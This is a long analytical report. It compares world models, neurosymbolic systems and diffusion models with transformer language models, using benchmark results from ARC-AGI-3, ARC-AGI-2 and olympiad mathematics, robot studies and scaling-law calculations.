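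A second experiment in the same work compares the two approaches more directly. The researchers trained imitation policies on the world model's internal representations, on Gemma 3 (Google's open model pretrained on text and images), and on a network that started from scratch. The world model's representations worked best, which supports the idea that predicting video teaches something about acting that a language model lacks. However, the world model was trained on Minecraft, while Gemma was trained on general internet data.

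### Robots with and without world prediction

The usual language-based competitor in robotics is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network pretrained on images and text that then learns to output movements. *RoboFollow* (2026) contrasts it with the world-action model, which predicts how the scene will change and uses that prediction to help choose an action. Supporters of world-action models argue that VLAs are trained in physics only indirectly. According to *DSWAM* (2026), which proposes one such world-action model, most VLAs learn mainly to map an image and an instruction to an action, so little in their training shows them how the scene responds.

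The best controlled test is *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026). It adds world prediction to VLA policies in four ways and compares each with a version that learns only actions. Across four real-robot tasks, the action-only policy succeeded 45.0% of the time, while the four policies with world prediction succeeded 56.3% to 73.8% of the time. Designs that tied prediction closely to action did well when objects stayed still, while designs that kept them separate did better with moving objects and unfamiliar conditions.

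These percentages are consistent with 20 attempts per task, or 80 per policy. With that many attempts, the gap between 45.0% and 56.3% could easily be chance, but the gap between 45.0% and 73.8% could not. Robotics success rates in general also deserve some suspicion. *RoboFollow* cites earlier benchmarks in which policies often relied on visual patterns in the scene and ignored what the instruction meant.

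All the policies in the study are VLAs, and the improvement comes from giving them one more thing to predict. So even at face value, the study doesn't show that world models beat language models. Developers can add a competing approach's best idea to the dominant one, as with recurrence in Kimi K3.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun thinks additions of this kind will not be enough. He accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code, but says that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (Wired, quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

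He argues that because a language model learns from text, its knowledge of the world is only as good as what people have written down. It also has no lasting memory of its own experience and works within a fixed context window. In his view, intelligence begins with acting in the physical world, which is too messy to capture in words. Predicting that world pixel by pixel wastes effort on details that cannot be predicted, so he thinks a system should predict in a representation that leaves those details out, and plan with those predictions.

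LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text a large language model trains on. The calculation shows that video is an enormous source of data, but it is less informative about how much of that data is useful. One second of looking at a wall is much like the next, whereas people have already condensed what they put into text.

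Critics reply that learning to predict words can produce a world model. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves and found that its internal activations encoded the board position. When they edited those activations, its predictions changed to fit the edited position. But a transformer can give correct answers even when its world model is wrong. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on taxi routes through New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, yet the street map implied by its predictions included streets that do not exist, and its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers closed a few real ones. So language models can form world models, as the critics say, but LeCun's side has reason to doubt how reliable those models are.

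Another reply to LeCun is that world models often use transformers, as V-JEPA 2 does for its encoder, so his argument is against learning from text rather than against the transformer.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), has yet to show that its approach works at scale. He left Meta in November 2025 to found it, so V-JEPA 2 is Meta's result. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion. It also reports that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the company is starting with fundamental research and will not have a product within months. LeCun has given no date for a first model.

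LeCun's research group has published mostly theory. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes two preprints from May 2026. The first, by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, concerns LeJEPA, a version of JEPA that prevents the constant-output problem by pushing the encoder's outputs toward a bell-curve distribution. They prove that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the true hidden variables of an environment, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so a planner that scores plans by distance to the goal would pick the same actions as with the true variables.

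The proof holds only if the hidden variables follow a bell curve and the training data cover the possible states evenly. On a simulated two-joint arm, LeJEPA recovered the joint angles almost perfectly with evenly spread data, reaching an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from an agent pursuing a goal, R² never rose above 0.5. Most robot recordings show a robot heading for a goal, so the proof may not apply to the data that companies have. The second preprint stress-tested current models and found them brittle.

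### ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules by playing

The best available check on LeCun's argument is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games are played on a 64-by-64 grid and come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

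The score for each level compares the number of actions a person needed with the number the AI needed:

level score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. The score depends on the number of actions, not the amount of thinking, so it favors an agent that can work out the consequences of a move before making it. World models are meant to provide this ability.

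Language models did very badly at first. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37% at the March 2026 release, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and ARC Prize's revision in April raised the best score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of these two models' replays in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found agents that noticed the effect of one action without fitting it into a general rule, or that mistook the game for a familiar one that has different rules. These are failures of world modelling, much as LeCun would predict.

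Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models.

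Squaring the score exaggerates the rise somewhat. An agent that finished every level with five times the human number of actions would score only 4%, and one that needed 1.26 times as many would score 63%. The human baseline may also have become easier to match. In March it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder, but the foundation's analysis of Astra uses the median player who finished. If the median player needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best, the same AI performance would score up to 2.25 times as high. That could raise a score of 0.5% to about 1.1%, so the change of baseline explains very little of the gain.

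Training on similar games is a more serious concern. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

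### Why Astra has two scores

The foundation also reports 99.9% for Astra on the same hidden games. The difference comes from the harness. On the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning between actions and condenses older material when the conversation gets long. Astra's Standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. With the adapter, its score never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting, about $17,300 against $26,100 at maximum effort, probably because the model did not have to work out the same rules again.

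OpenAI had pressed for this change. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objected to harnesses built for the benchmark. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the developer reports them and their cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

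The Standard score is fairer for ranking language models against one another, but the adapter score seems fairer for comparing them with agents that use learned world models, because a Dreamer-style agent also carries its memory from one step to the next. The gap between the two scores is also relevant to LeCun's point about memory. A language model does much worse without somewhere to store what it has learned, but ordinary software can provide that storage, at least for the length of a game.

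With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot learn how a new environment works and plan in it. But each game is deterministic, has fixed rules and a fixed goal, and can be fully described in a page of notes. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. Picking up an unfamiliar box is a different kind of problem, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

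### Agents that build an explicit model

Some agents go beyond taking notes and write the game's rules as a program, which they can run to test a plan without taking an action in the game. Rodionov (2026) reported in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* that one such agent, running on GPT-5.5, solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%.

The obvious question was how much of this came from the program. In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared four versions on the same games. The first kept only a written description of the rules. The second also had to maintain a program. The third received regular prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth also had to replay every past action in it and match the recorded screens cell by cell. All four could still write throwaway code.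 The average scores were:

| Language model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

A better language model or more reasoning usually helped more than any change to the world model. Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four rows. Checking the program against the record gave the highest score in every row, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the written description, weighted by price. Each version played each game only once, so small leads are weak evidence. On one game at the strongest setting, the checked version scored 4.8, while the version with only a description scored 90.6.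 That game lowered the checked version's average by more than 3 points, which is more than its lead in the last row.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent that used only a written description completed every level and scored 96.0. The version with the checked program scored 98.8 but used more than three times as many tokens. Both versions needed far fewer actions than people. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games did, so it may have seen them in training.

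Scores for other agents with explicit world models vary widely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported results on the public games, including 100.0% for Tycho, which has a helper agent build a testable game model, 78.4% for OPINE-World, and 38.1% for DreamTeam, which cost $18,000. Read-Grep-Bash, a simpler agent that searches its game logs and writes scripts, scored 50.2% in March, well above DreamTeam's score in May. In all the entries that build a world model, a language model writes it as code. No one has entered a neural world model like V-JEPA or Dreamer, so whether one would do worse is unknown. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) announced that the first competition prize for an open-source entry also went to a small language model that writes and runs Python.

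If language models are good at writing programs, as LeCun concedes, they can write a world model as a program instead of learning one from video. This works when a short program can describe the environment, but not when nobody knows how to write down the rules, as with crumpling cloth or a slippery box.

### Why there is no compute multiple

World models and language models have no loss in common, so researchers can't work out a compute multiple between them as they can for diffusion and autoregressive models, which do share a loss. A language model's loss depends on the probabilities it gives to tokens. V-JEPA's is a distance between lists of numbers that its own encoder produces, so if the encoder halved all its numbers, the loss would halve without any better prediction. The Genie line measures error on video frames.

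The two approaches could be compared by success at a shared task instead of by loss, for example by how much training compute each needs to grasp a cup 70% of the time. But a language model's training also teaches it translation, coding and everything else it can do, while Dreamer 4 trained for one game. It is unclear how much of the language model's compute to count toward grasping the cup. A fair comparison would also have to vary the compute of both approaches on the same task, whereas the robot studies hold the data fixed and report one success rate for each design.

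The closest available figure for the size of any advantage comes from Dreamer 4, which used one-hundredth as much data as VPT. But VPT is an older imitation agent, and the comparison covers only one game. Outsiders would struggle to produce a better figure because AMI and other leading developers of world models disclose little about their designs, training or tests, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

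## Do systems that join neural networks to symbolic reasoning keep their lead?

Neurosymbolic systems have twice held a clear lead over general language models on hard reasoning tests, in olympiad mathematics and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Both times, general models passed them within a year. Neurosymbolic systems keep their largest advantages on tasks with fixed rules, such as restacking blocks with a robot, although researchers have mostly measured these advantages against fairly weak general models.

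### Three ways to combine a network with rules

In one design, the neural network proposes steps and a checker verifies them. Many such systems use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, as the checker. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, the network might propose treating even and odd n separately. Lean then replaces the original goal with two smaller ones. If the network's next step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it and the network tries another. A proof that passes is correct, provided the formal statement matches the intended question.

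A network can also write a program for a computer to run. A language model asked for 48,317 × 2,906 gets the exact product if it writes one line of Python, but may get some digits wrong if it predicts them directly. In a variation common in robotics, the network writes the facts and the goal in a formal language, and a planning program searches for the steps.

Finally, a rule engine can do most of the reasoning and call the neural network only when the rules lead no further. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for geometry problems, works this way.

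### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine first derives every fact it can from the givens. If the goal isn't among them, the neural network adds something to the diagram, usually a point, and the engine runs again.

Take a triangle ABC with AB = AC, where the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Assume that the engine's rules can compare only two different triangles. The diagram contains just one, so the engine soon runs out of new facts. The network then proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine can continue:

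1. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint.
2. AD is a side of both triangle ABD and triangle ACD.
3. AB = AC is given, so the two triangles have three equal sides and are congruent.
4. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal, which is the goal.

If the engine still had not derived the goal, the network would propose another construction. The engine can derive every fact its rules allow about a fixed set of points, but infinitely many points could be added, so the network tries to guess a useful one. A bad guess wastes time but doesn't make the proof wrong, because the engine derives every step itself.

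The network learns to guess constructions by training on synthetic problems. Software draws random diagrams, runs the engine on them, and finds derived facts whose proofs need a point that the fact itself doesn't mention. Each such point is an example of a useful construction, so training needs no human proofs.

The method also works on much harder problems. Problem 4 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) concerns a triangle ABC, the centre I of the circle that touches its three sides, and the midpoint L of AB, among other points. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI such that the angle AEB is 90 degrees. E therefore lies on the circle with diameter AB, so LE = LB and the triangle LBE has equal angles at B and E. Since BI halves the angle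 ABC, LE is parallel to BC. The proof needs this fact and several pairs of similar triangles, all of which depend on E. The system finished the proof within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version of the problem.

AlphaGeometry 2 solves 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version, as Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. Its formal language can now express 88% of the problems, up from 66%. The system therefore solves about 95% of the problems it can express, and most of its failures are problems it cannot express. Much of the improvement came from people extending the language by hand, for example to cover moving points.

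Geometry also suits symbolic methods unusually well. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) matched a silver medallist on 30 olympiad problems using purely symbolic methods. Wu's method, which turns a diagram into polynomial equations, solved 27 of the 30 when combined with the first AlphaGeometry. In geometry, therefore, the symbolic engine already performs well alone, and the neural network improves on it.

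### Olympiad mathematics: a one-year lead

For algebra and number theory, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, in which a language model searches for proof steps and Lean checks them. People have written few formal proofs to train on, so the team trained a Gemini model to translate ordinary problems into Lean, and the model produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then learned by reinforcement learning, in which each proof that Lean accepted strengthened the language model so it could attempt harder problems. During the competition, it also practised on variations of the contest problems until it could solve the originals.

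In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six IMO problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. The systems had advantages over the contestants, because people first translated the problems into formal language for them and they took up to three days to solve some problems.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini in a mode called Deep Think officially reached the gold-medal standard (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It worked in ordinary language throughout and kept to the students' limit of 4.5 hours per session (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Google AI Cracks Gold at Maths Olympiad with Gemini Deep Think*). OpenAI's model got the same score. In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu,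 reported perfect scores under the organisers' grading.

| Olympiad | Systems | Score (of 42) | Gold threshold | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Problems translated by hand; minutes to three days |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | Ordinary language; 4.5 hours per session |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia, Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | Ran after the students' exam, to a deadline, with no human help |

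The problems change every year, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Relative to the gold threshold, the 2025 result was only one point better than the 2024 one. The bigger change was in the conditions, since a general model no longer needed people to translate the problems and finished in hours, while the specialised systems had taken days.

Google's language model had thus beaten AlphaProof's olympiad score before the AlphaProof paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. Google DeepMind had also tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and called the results promising. Formal systems offer certainty but give up most of the mathematics people have written, because little of it exists in formal language. A general model can learn from all of it and benefits from every improvement in the underlying language model. Deep Think also explores several approaches in parallel,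 according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025), so it does some of the searching AlphaProof did, but in ordinary language.

The 2026 results are less useful for comparing methods. Huawei and Xiaohongshu did not publish enough to compare model size, compute or number of attempts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), and either system might use a formal checker internally. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that agents based on Claude graded those answers. With several systems at the maximum score, the olympiad can no longer show which approach is ahead.

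The grading of those four models also shows where formal checking is still useful. Both AI and human graders can miss a subtle error in a written proof, whereas Lean checks every step. This matters more for research problems, which have no answer key. Formal checking may therefore survive mainly as a way to certify proofs that general models find. AlphaProof still needs improvement as a research tool, since its developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia.

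### ARC-AGI-2: a lead of a few months

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. It gets two guesses. People find the puzzles fairly easy, and at least two members of a human panel solved each one.

In the first competition on the original ARC puzzles, in 2020, the best entries were symbolic. Programmers wrote a library of operations, such as "rotate" or "recolour the largest shape", and software tried chains of them until one reproduced all the examples. This works only when the library contains the operations the rule needs and the rule is short, since 100 operations give 100 million possible chains of four. ARC-AGI-2 removed or redesigned tasks that were too vulnerable to this kind of search.

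Later solvers used language models to propose the rules. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one that Land built alone from three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each puzzle, the solver produces up to 29 candidate answers. Eleven come from programs that a model writes and the software runs, ten from pictures of the grids, and eight from reasoning over the grids as text. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates with their reasoning, and each gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. The solver submits the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

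ARC Prize announced the verified result on 3 February 2026. Land's solver scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72. The solver contained no model that its rivals lacked, so its 18.7-point lead came from organising general models better.

The programs contributed a fairly small part of this lead. In Land's analysis of the public puzzles, all 29 candidates ran on 130 of the test grids. Only programs found the right answer on 7 of these, only picture-based candidates on 6, and only text-based ones on 2. Without the programs, about 5% of the grids would therefore have had no correct candidate. In the verified run, an interface restriction prevented the models from testing and repairing their programs, which probably made the programs less useful.

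A program is also harder to check here than a proof in Lean. It can reproduce every example and still fail on the test grid, because several rules may fit the same examples. In one puzzle, water flows downward in all the examples, but the test grid adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges chose the majority's answer. In another, 12 candidates gave one wrong grid, 8 gave a second wrong grid and only one candidate was right. The judges found the right answer by comparing the candidates' reasoning, since running the programs could not show which was correct.

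Land expected his lead to shrink, noting that scores sometimes nearly doubled from one release of a model to the next. By July 2026, about five months after his result became public, general models had passed 90%. His method should also do better with newer models inside it, but its possible lead shrinks as single models approach 100%.

### Where rules still help a lot

The most favourable evidence for neurosymbolic systems comes from robots that handle objects in a fixed order. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University tested these systems in simulation on the Towers of Hanoi, using blocks instead of discs. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack one piece at a time without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one.

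The team fine-tuned one competitor, an open VLA called π0, on 300 recorded episodes. They also trained a version of π0 to follow short instructions, such as "pick the red block", and gave it perfect plans. The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up and placing blocks, none of which showed a complete game. A logic program used these to infer which moves are allowed and what each one changes. A standard planner then found the sequence of moves, and small networks controlled the arm.

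| Measure | VLA alone | VLA given perfect plans | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three-block puzzle | 34.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Four-block puzzle (new to all) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

Nobody wrote the rules of the puzzle into the neurosymbolic system, but people labelled the moves in the demonstrations, and the system received information about how the demonstrations link together. It also used an object detector that the team trained separately, and a user had to specify the start and goal. Gary Marcus, who has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, calls the system "purpose-built" in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* and says that a general system would have to induce what it needs for each occasion.

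Planning also explains less of the gap than the headline figures suggest. A three-block puzzle takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, all seven succeed about 38% of the time, close to the VLA's 34%. At 99% per move, the figure is 93%, close to the neurosymbolic system's 95%. This is only a rough check, because it treats the moves as independent, and the VLA's failures came mostly in the early moves. Duggan and colleagues found that most failures came from inaccurate movement, such as missed grasps, and that the VLA still performed poorly when given perfect plans. The object detector and the specialised control networks may therefore have contributed more to the three-block result than the planner did.

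The four-block result is better evidence for explicit rules. Both VLAs mostly made the opening move of the three-block game, including the one given the correct instruction. The neurosymbolic system could plan for a fourth block because its rules do not depend on the number of blocks.

However, a general language model can also plan. When Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules and pictures of the start and the goal, 84% of its plans were optimal and the rest were invalid. This is less reliable than a planner that is always right, and each plan took about a minute, but stronger models have come out since.

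The energy saving looks more durable. Fine-tuning the VLA took about 19 kilowatt-hours, 80 times as much as training the neurosymbolic system, which finished in 34 minutes. In use, the neurosymbolic system needed about 8% of the VLA's energy to move one block and 10% for the three-block puzzle. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* gives 5%, which is lower than the paper's measurements imply. The VLA can also learn many other tasks, so the extra energy used to train it goes toward more than one skill.

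Combined systems have a similar advantage in household simulators. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks around for the facts relevant to a task and writes them in a formal planning language, and a planner then finds the actions. The combination succeeded on 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld, well above unaided models of every size tested. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger model working alone.

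The gains were smaller when the tasks were more varied. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) split each instruction into basic steps, tracked which step the robot had reached, and gave the VLA only the current step. On the LIBERO benchmark of simulated handling tasks, this raised the success rate from 71.2% to 76.5% with the same underlying model. On a harder variant it rose from 45.4% to 51.8%, and on a physical robot from 40% to 60%. Software can plan and track state exactly, and these are often the hard part of a puzzle with strict rules. Much of the difficulty in ordinary handling is in seeing and gripping, where explicit rules help less.

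### Are coding agents already neurosymbolic?

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that the neurosymbolic approach has already won. The advance he means is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He points to its leaked source code, where a central file of 3,167 lines matches patterns using explicit if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He thinks Anthropic used rules because a language model alone is too erratic when a pattern has to be exactly right. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. His other neurosymbolic examples are AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets ChatGPT run programs.

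Marcus did not invent this broad definition to fit Claude Code. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems do the opposite, and it counts algorithms, equations and computer code as symbolic tools. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, defends him by quoting his 2018 paper, which said deep learning should be kept as one tool among many.

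Critics on Hacker News reply that he has retreated to a much weaker claim. One writes that if giving a language model a Python interpreter counts as a win for his side, the big AI companies have been winning since 2022. Another notes that in 2021 OpenAI showed a version of GPT-3 writing Python. The critics are anonymous, but their argument is persuasive. The Python interpreter has hardly changed since 2022, so it cannot explain why the agents that use it keep improving, while the models that write the programs have become far better. Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 experiments support the critics, since a better language model usually raised the score more than an explicit program did.

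The leaked file does not settle the question either, because large programs commonly contain hundreds of branches and Marcus does not compare the same model with and without the rules. A harness could easily account for much of Claude Code's usefulness, but the file's size is not evidence of how much.

The critics' argument also has a gap, because symbolic tools can improve the network during training. Every proof that Lean accepted helped train AlphaProof's language model, and developers can likewise train a coding model on whether its programs pass their tests. The network keeps some of the benefit when the tool is absent, so a later gain that seems to come from the network alone may be partly due to training with such a tool.

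Whether neurosymbolic systems have kept their lead depends on what counts as one. Under Marcus's definition they are ahead almost everywhere, because every leading coding agent runs programs and works inside ordinary software. But most of those agents are built around a transformer, so their success does not mean that anything has overtaken transformers. A narrower definition requires a specialised symbolic part to do reasoning that the network cannot do reliably. Systems that meet it led for a year in olympiad mathematics and for at most about five months on ARC-AGI-2. They still lead in block puzzles and simulated homes, where nobody has yet published the same tests with the strongest models of late 2026. Only the narrower definition is useful for forecasting a change of leader, since a transformer with a Python interpreter already meets the broader one.

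## How could one tell that a trailing approach has rising returns?

AlphaProof's lead in olympiad mathematics and Land's lead on ARC-AGI-2 both disappeared within a year because general language models were improving faster. An approach that trails today could also catch up by improving faster, but a single comparison cannot show this. The trailing approach may gain more than the transformer from each increase in training compute or from each increase in research.

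A test at one scale can't show whether an approach gains on the transformer as compute grows. For example, if an approach needs 16 times the transformer's compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but that multiple halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, it needs only twice as much at 10²⁶.

Low current performance can also hide high returns to research. Suppose two new approaches have each had 50 person-years of work, and both need four times the transformer's compute. If r, the return on research, is 2, another 50 person-years is enough to match today's transformer. If r is 0.5, it takes another 750. Funders who look only at the fourfold gap would treat the two approaches alike.

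### Where the fitted curves would meet

Wang's study of diffusion has the best data for working out a crossover from compute alone. With the laws that Wang and colleagues fitted for autoregressive models and for plain masked diffusion, the two losses are equal when

40.95 × C^(−0.0618) = 57.87 × C^(−0.0659)

C^0.0041 = 57.87 / 40.95 = 1.413

log₁₀ C = 0.1502 / 0.0041 = 36.6

On these curves, diffusion's compute multiple is about 12.7 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and falls by about 14% with each tenfold increase in compute. It is still about 5 at 10²⁶ FLOPs, the level that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below, and reaches 1 only at 10^36.6 FLOPs, about 40 billion times as much compute as 10²⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the increase from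 10²⁶ to 10^36.6 FLOPs would take about 17 years.

The calculation is also very sensitive to rounding, because it divides by the difference between two nearly equal exponents. The published exponents have four decimal places, so the difference could be anything from 0.0040 to 0.0042, which puts the crossover anywhere from 10^35.8 to 10^37.5 FLOPs. Rounding the exponents to two places, 0.06 and 0.07, moves the crossover to 10^15 FLOPs, which would mean that diffusion overtook at a scale far below the smallest run in the study.

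The other designs in the study give even stranger answers:

| Diffusion design | Multiple at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Fitted law | Crossover | Range from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masked, exact scoring | 12.8 | 57.87 × C^(−0.0659) | 10^36.6 | 10^35.8 to 10^37.5 |
| Same models, random-order scoring | 17.8 | 49.93 × C^(−0.0623) | 10^172 | 10^143 to 10^215 |
| 32-token blocks, one network | 9.6 | 55.54 × C^(−0.0654) | 10^36.8 | 10^35.8 to 10^37.8 |
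| 32-token blocks, encoder and decoder | 7.8 | 47.79 × C^(−0.0624) | 10^112 | 10^96 to 10^134 |
| 8-token blocks, encoder and decoder | 4.6 | 48.52 × C^(−0.0635) | 10^43 | 10^41 to 10^46 |

None of these crossovers is a usable forecast. The top two rows describe the same trained models scored in two ways, and the change in scoring moves the crossover by about 135 powers of ten. The split network needs less compute than the single network at every budget, yet its curve takes far longer to meet the autoregressive one.

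The form of the law is also a problem, because it has no floor on the loss. At 10^36.6 FLOPs, both curves give a loss of about 0.22, which means a typical probability of 80% on each correct token. The text in this data is too unpredictable for that. A law with a floor E has the form L = E + a × C^α. When Wang and colleagues refitted their results with a shared floor, a value around 1.5 halved the typical fitting error and removed most of the error in their prediction for a larger run. But any floor between 1.2 and 1.8 fits almost as well, so their data don't determine its value.

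Which approach has the steeper curve depends on the assumed loss floor. With no floor, the exponents are −0.062 for the autoregressive models and −0.063 for the split network with 16-token blocks. With a floor of 1.0 they are −0.101 and −0.097, and with a floor of 1.5 they are −0.147 and −0.131. With the 1.5 floor, the autoregressive model gains more from compute, and diffusion's compute multiple rises by about 28% with each tenfold increase in compute, from 6.3 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to nearly 30 at 10²⁶. The two losses would still move closer together because both would be approaching the same floor, so a plot of loss could make diffusion appear to be catching up while its compute disadvantage was growing.

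Other studies do not settle whether the slopes differ. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 16-fold estimate, describes diffusion's rate of improvement as comparable to that of autoregressive models, as does *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Fitted exponents for transformers alone range from about 0.06 in Wang's study to 0.154 in an influential 2022 study, a spread more than 20 times the difference between diffusion and autoregression. Much of that spread comes from differences in loss floors, text and tokenizers.

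How researchers count compute can also change a curve's slope. In Wang's smallest models, with 19 million parameters, comparing tokens takes 29% of masked diffusion's training compute and 17% of the autoregressive model's. In the largest, with 2.1 billion, the shares are 10% and 5%. The rule of thumb that Nie and colleagues used leaves this work out, so it understates diffusion's compute more than the autoregressive model's, especially at small sizes. This makes diffusion's curve look less steep than it is.

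### Would small tests have picked out the transformer?

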